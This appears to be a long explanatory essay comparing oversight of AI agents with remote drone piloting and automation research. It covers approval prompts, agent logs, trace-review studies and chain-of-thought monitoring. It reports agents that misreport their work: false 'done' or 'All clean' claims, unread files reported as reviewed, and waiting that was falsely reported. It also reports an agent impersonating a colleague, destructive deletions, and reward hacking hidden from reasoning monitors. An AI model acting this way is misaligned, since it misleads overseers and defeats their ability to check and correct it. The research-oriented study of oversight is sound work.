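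One longer example that Wang and colleagues discuss does include changes of this kind. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. An overseer who checked halfway through would have seen an agent waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's name.

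An overseer has several chances to catch a slow error, but those chances are not independent. Someone who checked every 30 minutes over five hours would look about ten times. If they don't know that Python and MATLAB number lists differently, they are no more likely to notice the biologists' shifted labels on the tenth look than on the first.

### What approval prompts cost

Approval prompts are move-and-wait with the roles reversed: Ferrell's operators waited for the machine, and here the machine waits for a person. The cost in time follows the same pattern as Ferrell's formula:

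total time = time the agent needs on its own + number of prompts × average time to an answer

Suppose an agent takes 45 seconds and ten actions to carry out an instruction, which is close to the typical figures for Claude Code. If the overseer has to approve each action and takes 15 seconds each time, the job takes 195 seconds, more than four times as long, and the overseer has to stay at the screen throughout. In a run of 500 actions, the approvals would add just over two hours. If the run continued overnight, the first approval prompt after the overseer went to bed would halt it until morning.

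Under the formula, there are two ways to save time without hurrying the overseer, and both reduce the number of prompts. One is to ask about several actions together, so that ten changes need one wait instead of ten. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's own agent does this by preparing destructive changes, showing the user a list of what would be different, and applying nothing until the user accepts.

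The other is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. At the rate Anthropic found, the four or so prompts in a run of 500 actions would delay it by one minute if the overseer answered each in 15 seconds, or by 80 minutes if the overseer answered each in 20 minutes. But the software has to recognise these actions beforehand. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. If that explanation is accurate, which it may not be, a rule that relied on the agent to recognise dangerous actions would have failed. A prompt triggered by any request to delete a volume would have appeared whatever the agent believed.

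One approval can also cover far more than the overseer realises. In the robot-arm experiments, the operator waited to see what a move had done, but an approval prompt shows only what the agent proposes to do, and the actual effects may differ. The September developer might have seen a request to run a script that cleared out an old copy of the project. Approving it would have been reasonable because that was part of the job, but it would also have permitted all 55,550 deletions.

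The situation may also change during the wait. If an agent asks at 11 p.m. to overwrite a file and the engineer agrees at 8 a.m., a colleague may have edited that file in between. The same command would now destroy the colleague's work. A long wait can make an approval unsafe unless the software checks for changes before acting.

The agent also has to be unable to continue without an answer. Yue had asked her agent to confirm before acting, and she trusted it because it had done well on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue suspects the volume of email in her real inbox triggered compaction, which condenses a long session to fit within the model's working memory and can drop earlier instructions. If the surrounding software had enforced an approval prompt, it would have held back the deletions even if the model had forgotten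 her instruction.

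## What does a remote pilot fail to perceive?

A long intervention window doesn't help an overseer who never notices the problem. Pilots on board an aircraft notice many problems without looking for them, because the engine changes pitch, the seat shakes or the cockpit smells of smoke. A remote pilot in a ground station gets none of these cues unless the aircraft carries a sensor for them and the station can present them.

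### What pilots on board notice without looking

*Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compares what pilots perceive on board with what they perceive remotely. Pilots use sight more than any other sense, but it is sharp only within about one degree of where they are looking. In an older experiment that Williams cites, people looking straight at a DC-3 airliner five miles away always detected it, but when it was 10 degrees off to the side, their chance of detecting it fell below 20%. Similarly, a pilot reading one instrument has difficulty seeing the others, so they have to keep scanning the panel.

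A pilot in the cockpit can notice things without looking at them. Pilots learn the normal sounds of their aircraft, such as the flaps or landing gear moving, and notice when one changes. They sense turns and acceleration through the inner ear, feel the controls stiffen or go slack, and catch movement at the edge of their vision. On Swissair Flight 111, which crashed in 1998 after a fire on board, the crew smelled smoke three minutes before they saw any.

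These cues also reinforce one another. People detect a faint flickering light more easily when they also hear a sound, and Williams thinks something similar helps pilots diagnose faults quickly. Shaking alone could mean turbulence or a failing engine. If it comes with a loud bang and a swing to one side, the engine is the more likely cause.

Williams listed the kinds of cue available in several emergencies, drawing partly on a questionnaire sent to manufacturers of unmanned aircraft. In a stall, the wings lose lift because air no longer flows over them properly, and an unusual attitude is an abnormal tilt or pitch.

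| Event | Kinds of cue on board | Kinds of cue at the ground station | What the remote pilot has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 6 | 2 | Engine displays, warning sound |
| Icing | 6 | 1 | Engine displays |
| Stall | 6 | 2 | Airspeed and power displays, warning sound |
| Turbulence | 4 | 2 | Flight displays, turbulence warning |
| Unusual attitude | 4 | 1 | Flight displays |

The counts are a rough guide, since one clear alarm may be more useful than several faint vibrations, and some ground stations lack some of the items in the last column. Williams thinks it matters more that the missing cues are the ones pilots notice without deliberately paying attention. Without them, a remote pilot usually has to be looking at the right display at the right time.

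Losing a cue can occasionally be an advantage. If an aircraft banks very slowly, the pilot's inner ear may not register the turn, and when the wings level again the pilot feels a bank in the opposite direction. A remote pilot in a stationary chair does not experience this illusion. Williams cites an FAA estimate that disorientation causes 5% to 10% of general aviation accidents, and that 90% of these are fatal. But remote pilots can still be mistaken about an aircraft's location or attitude, and such mistakes played a part in 10% of unmanned accidents in one set of military data.

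### The view from the ground station

The pilot of a Predator, a US Air Force surveillance and attack aircraft, flew it with a joystick and pedals while watching video from a forward camera. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reports that the camera covered 30 degrees. A person's normal field of view is about 200 degrees wide. Hobbs compares the remote pilot's view to looking through a soda straw.

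A camera can also create illusions. Hobbs and Null, in *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, collected 90 incidents from 23 remote pilots. One pilot sometimes used a movable camera during landings to check that the aircraft would clear its turns. When a colleague swung the camera, the aircraft appeared to be turning, and the pilot had to concentrate on not correcting for it. On board, the pilot's inner ear would have sensed no turn.

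Most of the other information arrives on screens, often as text. On some systems the airspeed is a number that turns yellow or red only when it passes a limit. A traditional dial has coloured arcs around its edge, so the pilot can see how close the needle is to the limit and how quickly it is approaching. The problem was worse on the Global Hawk, a large and highly automated surveillance aircraft. Its status reports were in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that programmers use, and they included no trends. Even an operator who could decode them would have had trouble anticipating what comes next, which is Endsley's third level of situation awareness.

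Ground stations can also fail to display their own state. Williams's 2004 review describes a crew whose Shadow, a small Army surveillance aircraft, was damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's damaged antenna didn't receive it. The command stayed pending in the station's software, with no clear indication on the screen. When the crew took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, that aircraft received the command, stopped its engine and crashed. The crew had also skipped items on the checklist for taking control, so the display was only part of the cause.

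### What the missing cues would have revealed

One remote pilot in Hobbs's chapter told an aircraft to climb to about 5,000 feet and level off. The throttle stuck, so the aircraft kept climbing, and the pilot, who had only digital gauges, didn't realise until it was 300 feet too high. In an ordinary aircraft, the pilot would have expected the engine note to drop and the climb to ease off, and would have noticed when neither happened.

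The pilot also mentioned the delay in the data link, but that can explain only a small part of the 300-foot overshoot. A round trip by satellite typically takes one second, and even an aircraft climbing briskly at 3,000 feet per minute rises just 50 feet in that time. Most of the overshoot must have come from the time the pilot took to recognise what the gauges meant.

Hobbs also mentions a pilot who apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. The Daily Herald, reprinting a Washington Post investigation, describes such a case involving a Predator drone near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in January 2010. A pilot on board who flew upside down for any length of time would feel gravity pull them against the seat straps and see loose objects fall to the roof. The remote pilot sat in a chair that stayed upright and had neither cue.

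The effect of remoteness is harder to judge with icing, because a remote crew may detect the ice and still lose the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force investigated a Predator crash in which the crew found ice by turning the targeting camera to face backwards. The aircraft's systems had detected it too. The Predator still stalled, and its last transmission showed it pointing steeply downwards after losing about 10,000 feet. A pilot on board might have seen ice on the windscreen wipers or felt the controls stiffen without aiming a camera, but it isn't clear that noticing the ice earlier would have saved the aircraft.

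### How much do missing cues contribute to accidents?

Remotely piloted aircraft have crashed far more often than aircraft with a pilot on board. Hobbs cites US Army rates of 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for remotely piloted aircraft and 4.4 for manned ones. The Army acknowledges that the figure for remotely piloted aircraft may be too low because many accidents go unreported. In 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 of its remotely piloted MQ-9 Reapers per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 manned aircraft. Hobbs considers this comparison more reliable because it counts only destroyed aircraft, which are harder to leave out of the records.

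Distance accounts for only part of these gaps. Many of the unmanned aircraft had few backup systems and used components without the usual certification. According to Williams's 2004 review, their designers gave more weight to saving money than designers of manned aircraft did. Some had wooden propellers or poor seals against rain. Their small size also made them vulnerable to ice. A tenth of an inch on the wings of a Pioneer, a Navy surveillance aircraft, is equivalent to an inch on a Boeing 747. For most of the systems in the review, mechanical and electrical failures caused at least as many accidents as human error.

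Estimates of the human contribution to accidents vary widely. An Air Force study of 221 military accidents between 1994 and 2003 found human factors in 133 of them, or 60.2%, according to Aviation Today. The same article mentions a Defense Department study that put human error at 17%, and others that put it between 34% and 51%. In Williams's review, the share ranged from 21% for the Shadow to 67% for the Predator. Many of the records behind these figures were one-sentence descriptions, and the Army had until recently investigated unmanned aircraft accidents as if they were ground vehicle accidents.

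"Human factors" also covers much more than missing cues. Two of the aircraft in the review, the Hunter and the Pioneer, had a pilot who stood beside the runway and watched them take off and land. When an aircraft flies towards this pilot, the left and right controls are reversed. Errors during take-off and landing made up about two-thirds of the Hunter's human-factors accidents and more than three-quarters of the Pioneer's, although these pilots could see the aircraft.

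In the 2008 report, Williams re-examined these accidents to see whether missing sensory information had played a part. It had in 16.6% of Shadow accidents, 18.8% of Hunter accidents and 16.7% of Predator accidents, but only 3.3% of Pioneer accidents. The shares were much higher among human-factors accidents, reaching 80% for the Shadow, though that was four accidents out of five. Williams made these judgments alone. The true shares could be higher, because the records often did not show how quickly the pilot had learned of a failure.

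Missing cues seem to cause some accidents, but they don't seem to be the main reason the unmanned rate is higher than the manned rate. If better cues prevented one accident in six, the Army's unmanned rate would fall from 49.3 to about 41 per 100,000 hours, still more than nine times the manned rate. This gives only a rough sense of scale because the figures come from different aircraft and years.

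Human error seems to have become a larger part of the problem in more recent years. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, up from 17% in the previous three years, but does not separate errors caused by missing cues from other errors. Mechanical losses also continue. Task & Purpose describes a 2025 Reaper crash that investigators traced to a damaged wire in the fuel system. The remote crew tried twice to restart the engine, but the investigators concluded that the crew could not have saved the aircraft, and better cues would have made no difference.

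### Adding sound and touch

Engineers can return some of the missing cues to the ground station. Williams's 2008 report describes an experiment by Draper and colleagues in 2000, in which pilots faced sudden turbulence. The camera picture shook in every condition, and some conditions added a one-second joystick vibration, a one-second tone, or both. The researchers measured how accurately the pilots landed, how aware of the turbulence they felt, and whether they could tell if the aircraft was mainly pitching or rolling. The vibration alerted pilots more effectively than the picture alone or the picture with the tone.

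The vibration would be harder to use with a real aircraft. A sensor would have to distinguish turbulence from a single bump, and pilots might start to ignore a joystick that vibrated too often. Many remote pilots don't keep their hands on the controls anyway, because the aircraft largely flies itself.

Lam and colleagues tested a different use of touch in 2007. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft among buildings with a joystick that pushed back when they steered towards one. They had fewer collisions when the joystick pushed back than when it didn't. They may not have detected the buildings sooner, since the joystick also made it physically harder to steer the wrong way.

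Sound from the aircraft may be a simpler remedy. According to a NASA summary of lessons learned, quoted in Aviation Today, relaying the aircraft's noise to the ground station "proved invaluable" and may have saved some aircraft. The summary is based on experience rather than an experiment, so it doesn't measure the benefit. Williams suggests that an artificial engine sound would also work if it rose and fell with the engine's speed. The pilot with the stuck throttle might then have heard that the engine was still working too hard.

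A sound must be distinctive to help a pilot diagnose a problem. When the engine failed on a Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006, the station sounded an alarm, but it used the same tone for every warning. Williams also recommends keeping false alarms very rare, so that pilots aren't tempted to ignore the warnings or switch them off.

### When the video works but the viewers misread it

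Extra cues would probably not have prevented one of the best-documented failures involving a remotely piloted aircraft, because the people involved had a working video feed for hours. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada was following three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, where US special forces were operating. The ground commander came to believe that the vehicles held insurgents trying to outflank his unit, and coalition aircraft attacked. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

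The investigation faulted the Predator crew and command posts in Afghanistan, not the camera. It found that the crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or downplayed information that the convoy might not be hostile. The command posts had failed to analyse the situation and to give the ground commander the evidence that the convoy was not a threat. He did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading.

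Much of this information reached people as text. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes how one analyst watched the video while another typed up conclusions, which went to screeners, who passed them by chat to a coordinator in Nevada. The wording became less accurate along the way. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which reconstructs the attack from the investigation file, reports that "children" became "possible children". Air Force General Robert Otto, who led a separate investigation, concluded that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents in the convoy "to be transformed into military aged males" (quoted in Type Investigations, 2013).

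In Endsley's terms, somebody had noticed the children, but the people deciding on the attack did not understand what their presence meant. During the flight, a commander in Florida doubled the number of screeners, but this did not solve the problem because they all had the same narrow picture. They needed knowledge from outside it, such as who the travellers were and why they were on the road.

Missing context may be only part of the explanation. Holder (2022) argues that the crews were looking for grounds for a strike they had already decided on, and never seriously considered that the occupants might be civilians. The finding that the Predator crew downplayed contrary information fits this reading. If Holder is right, more context would not have helped unless someone had been willing to change their mind.

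The attack ended when a helicopter crew saw brightly coloured clothing and stopped firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The clothing changed how the crew understood the scene, but only after people had been hit.

A drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 involved a failure at the first level, noticing. It killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. NextDraft's *Droned Out* quotes a New York Times report that the surveillance video showed at least one child in the area about two minutes before the launch. The general who investigated said viewers could easily have missed the child in real time. Reviewers could find the child in the recording, but only after the strike.

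### Does safety make remote pilots less attentive?

A remote pilot will not die in a crash, and it seems plausible that this weakens attention. Remotely piloted aircraft have higher accident rates, which is consistent with this idea, but cheap components and missing cues could also explain them. Testing the idea would require comparing pilots who had identical displays and workloads and differed only in personal risk, which the accident figures don't allow.

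Personal danger does not prevent error. Williams's 2004 review cites estimates that human error contributes to 70% to 80% of accidents in manned aircraft. Remote crews can also concentrate hard on the wrong thing. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, investigators blamed an October 2009 crash on "channelized attention", meaning that the pilots of both crews involved in handing over control of the aircraft focused so narrowly that they lost sight of the wider situation. At Uruzgan, the ground commander believed that his own unit was under threat and still misjudged the convoy. The danger may even have made an attack seem more likely to him.

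## What do an agent's logs and reports leave out?

A remote pilot perceives only what the aircraft's sensors detect and the ground station displays. The overseer of an AI agent also works from a screen, but much of what it shows is text the agent wrote about its own work.

### From an action to a report

A coding agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for mistakes and untidy formatting, and told the developer "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between developers and agents, describes the case. The result of the check had to pass through several stages to reach the developer, and each stage could lose or change part of it.

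The information began in the agent's environment, here the code files. The *raw tool output* is what Biome, a code checker, returned. The agent kept only the lines containing "Checked". The one line left showed that Biome had checked 236 files in 144 milliseconds and applied no fixes. Biome can print that line even when it has found errors, and the filter would have removed the lines describing them. The *log* stores the command and its filtered output, so even an accurate log can omit errors that Biome reported.

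The *stated reasoning* is the text in which the model works out what the output means and what to do next. Here the model can misread "no fixes applied" as "no problems found". A *summary* condenses many steps into a few lines. Two other checks in the same session had succeeded, so a summary could easily list all three as passed. The *final report* reduced the result to "All clean."

An overseer can miss information for three reasons. It may never have been recorded, like any errors the filter removed. It may be in the record but hard to find among thousands of words. Or the agent may misreport what the record contains. Searching the log more carefully can uncover information that was hard to find or misreported, but not information that was never recorded.

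### What people miss in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries and regular screenshots.

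In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it while it worked. Together, the person and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

The one faulty food order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll to a section of appetisers whose heading was already visible. With the aquarium passes, the most common problem was a missing youth price, which the agent estimated in six attempts. Three participants noticed the estimate, but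 none got the right answer.

Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point or not checking straight away, and asynchronous overseers normally don't check straight away.

The second study tested ways to shorten the trace. Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right, using three designs:

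- *Flowchart* displayed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- *Citation* explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- *Specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Design | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments overall | Average time |
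|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Specification did best, but it took longest, and some participants felt lost without the order of events. The comparison is weak because each design came with its own tasks, and Specification may have had easier ones. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments out of 23.

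For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that kept the full trace, added the requirements and assumptions, and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. Each participant used the original trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four.

| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
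|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in missed errors (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. Confidence in missed errors, for example, rose by 1.18 points, while individual scores typically varied by about 1.35 points. The ratio is just under 0.9, which the correction lowers to 0.85. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

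The new interface helped people find errors faster, barely changed their accuracy, and made them much more confident when they had missed something. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from how they judged correct answers. They wrongly rejected two of these with the original trace and none with the new interface.

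The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For speed, it runs from a slight loss to a very large gain. For accuracy, it runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the interface may still help. For confidence, it lies just above zero, but that calculation treats the missed errors as independent, although some participants must have contributed more than one.

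Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' detailed observations are valuable for showing how people go wrong, but the samples are too small to establish how often this happens. The third study's results are also hard to apply to everyday use. Participants had an open browser and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand, and software might write them less well.

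### Why a sensible-looking process persuades

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Judging the process this way is a fair test of the agent's plan, but reveals little about how well the agent carried it out. For example, opening the aquarium's website, finding the prices and comparing the totals is a sensible way to work out the savings, but an agent that guesses one of the prices can display the same steps.

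A summary makes this worse because it removes the details that distinguish the two cases. The Flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest accuracy on wrong answers. Some participants also accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence for it, although they had not opened every screenshot. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

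The ticks in the new interface had a similar weakness because they were based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, a green tick appeared beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

In Passi and Singh's fieldwork, an agent compared average fruit-fly speeds with the light on and off, using speeds from a single fly. The lead researcher called this shortcut "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The biologists needed more than an overview to find it, because a summary that described the comparison without mentioning the single fly would have sounded fine.

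The same researcher had a quick visual check for the leg-movement task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of the two leg tips should show one moving forward as the other moves back. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But even this expert's check can't catch labels that have shifted by one frame, because the lines still alternate.

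### What never enters the record

Logs record events, so an agent's omissions are hard to capture in them. In the aquarium task, the website offered a different price to Washington State residents, but visitors had to tick a box to claim it. Magentic-UI left the box empty, so it treated the family as non-residents. On the website of a Seattle children's museum, where all the prices appeared on one page, it consistently assumed that the visitors were residents. In both cases, the page layout seems to have determined the agent's assumption. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

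A failed search leaves an entry in the log that looks much like the entries around it. The agent then tries something else, and a few steps later it can use an estimate alongside real prices in a calculation. In the second study, one participant preferred Specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. This participant felt that the other two designs conveyed unfounded confidence.

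The options that an agent considered and dropped are even harder to show. The model may never have written them down, and a list of everything it could have done instead would be endless. Passi and Singh add that designers often start from what the system can easily display. A scrolling list of tool calls takes little effort to produce, but it doesn't help anyone notice that the agent has kept false information from one of them. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search had been complete.

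Test results have the same limitation, because a passing test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair insecure code. One program built a system command from text supplied by outsiders, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous step in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 such failures in 1,030 runs using GPT-4o-mini. That model is much older and weaker than today's, so the rate may not apply to current agents, but a log of passing tests from a newer agent would look just as reassuring.

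Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them, about one in seven, the records did not show the state of the work clearly enough to determine exactly what was wrong with the claim.

### When the written reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts

An agent's stated reasoning might reveal a shortcut that its report leaves out. But a result in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) suggests that training can make the reasoning less informative. Models in training sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

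Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

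An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run after Google removed visibility of the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

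The run was not part of any production model, and even at its end the written reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it remained useful, though less so than before. It will probably become less useful over time. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research into two abilities that could weaken it: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what appears in the written steps. Better base models and some design changes strengthen the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can strengthen the second. The OpenAI researchers call their measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

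### How often final reports are wrong

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false completion reports directly by asking agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they did it. It tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every collection was small enough to fit in the model's working memory, and nothing in the task stopped the agent from reading it all.

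In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the user. In just over half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the rest it disclosed it.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that defects might remain.

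In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues made agents share the work with subagents, which are helper agents that the main one can start. This made the agents more likely to cover every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One possible explanation is that training rewards a convincing report of success, which takes less effort than the work itself. The experiments did not test this.

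The tasks were designed to be demanding, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Yang and colleagues studied a more ordinary sample of 435 work reports, drawn at random from real coding sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. Of those 162 reports, 57 had three or more. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence or contradicted it, so some of these claims may have been true.

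Many of the false reports contained a good deal of truth. In one session, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request the developer cared about had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a fix was live and the service healthy. The health check was real, but it was of the previous version. An overseer who saw the test results or the health check in the log could reasonably have taken either as confirmation.

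After a user challenged a claim, fixing the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed, so they don't measure the effects of errors that users accepted.

An agent's report may also mislead an AI reviewer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents operating simulated personal apps, where a database recorded whether each task had succeeded. Among the agent designs that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures included a false claim of success. AI models acting as judges tended to treat confident closing language, or a long series of actions, as evidence that the agent had finished the task. In some cases, the agent had only read information and changed nothing.

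### What a good log makes possible

Smyth and colleagues could expose the false claims because they had complete transcripts. They checked whether an agent had opened a file by searching the tool results for lines that appeared only in that file, which required no judgment about the agent's intentions or the quality of its work. A remote pilot cannot recover a sound that no microphone picked up, but software can store every command an agent issues and every response it receives.

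Other evidence also suggests that the information a reviewer needs is often in the record. Yang and colleagues built a program that compared reports with the earlier records of the same session. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced also usually contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. For misreported and buried information, then, the main difficulty is getting a person or program to check the relevant part of the record.

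Digital work can often be repeated too. The developer could have rerun Biome without the filter to see the full output, and the biologists could repeat their analysis as often as they liked. But repeating a step shows what happens now, which may differ from what the agent saw. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and a deleted file can no longer be inspected.

A complete log also takes some effort to assemble. Products store subagents' work in different ways, and Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records separately before they could tell what the agents had read during a run. Searching the log works only if the overseer knows what to look for. An overseer who suspects that the agent skipped a file can check in seconds, but one who has never heard of the aquarium's discount for residents has no reason to look for an empty box.

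## How do overseers lose track of what a system is doing?

An overseer who has a complete log and enough background to read it can still lose track of the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens to the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires a feel for the plant that operators used to get from running it themselves.

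Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

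A control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly and the system pumps in more liquid to keep the level steady, the operator sees a normal level until the pump can no longer keep up. An AI agent can similarly hide a failed step by working around it, as Magentic-UI did when it estimated a missing ticket price.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and experience in industry, not from an experiment of its own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

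### Slower decisions after a failure

People who have been monitoring automation instead of doing the task themselves are slower and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied it with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, did some of the work and then failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

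Endsley and Kiris suggest that overseers lose track of a system because they become complacent and watch less carefully, because automation changes the feedback they receive, and because they go from using information to just receiving it. For example, people have to compare the alternatives when they choose a route themselves, but they can watch a program choose one from the same map without comparing anything.

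Later experiments looked at which parts of a task people need to keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people work with several divisions of labour between person and computer. People recovered less well from a failure if the computer had carried out the actions for them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes pilots who had to track, monitor and deal with targets at the same time. In one condition, a computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. In another, the pilot made the final decision to release it. Pilots who made that decision responded faster on the monitoring task, which they always did by hand.

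An approval prompt also leaves one decision to a person, so it might help an overseer stay alert in the same way. But the pilots were busy with two other manual tasks, and an overseer answering the fortieth routine prompt of the day may have no such tasks.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improves performance while it works, but makes people more dependent on it, which can lead to worse performance when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviews this research, concludes that people who share a task with the automation stay more aware than those who hand it over completely, though generally not enough to remove the problem. Reliability can make the problem worse, because people have less reason to watch a system that seldom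 fails. People also spend the time it frees on other work, which draws their attention further away.

Some researchers object to ranking systems by level of automation, as these studies do, because it treats people and machines as interchangeable and assumes a fixed division of work between them. Endsley and Kaber have both replied that the levels only describe who does what, and can change from moment to moment. The level often changes during work with coding agents. A developer may write the plan with the agent, approve the first few commands and then leave it to run alone. No single level describes that session, but the developer will probably be least prepared for a failure in the part that ran unattended.

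### A mistaken belief at Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Arizona border for US Customs and Border Protection. A pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station at an Army airfield. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

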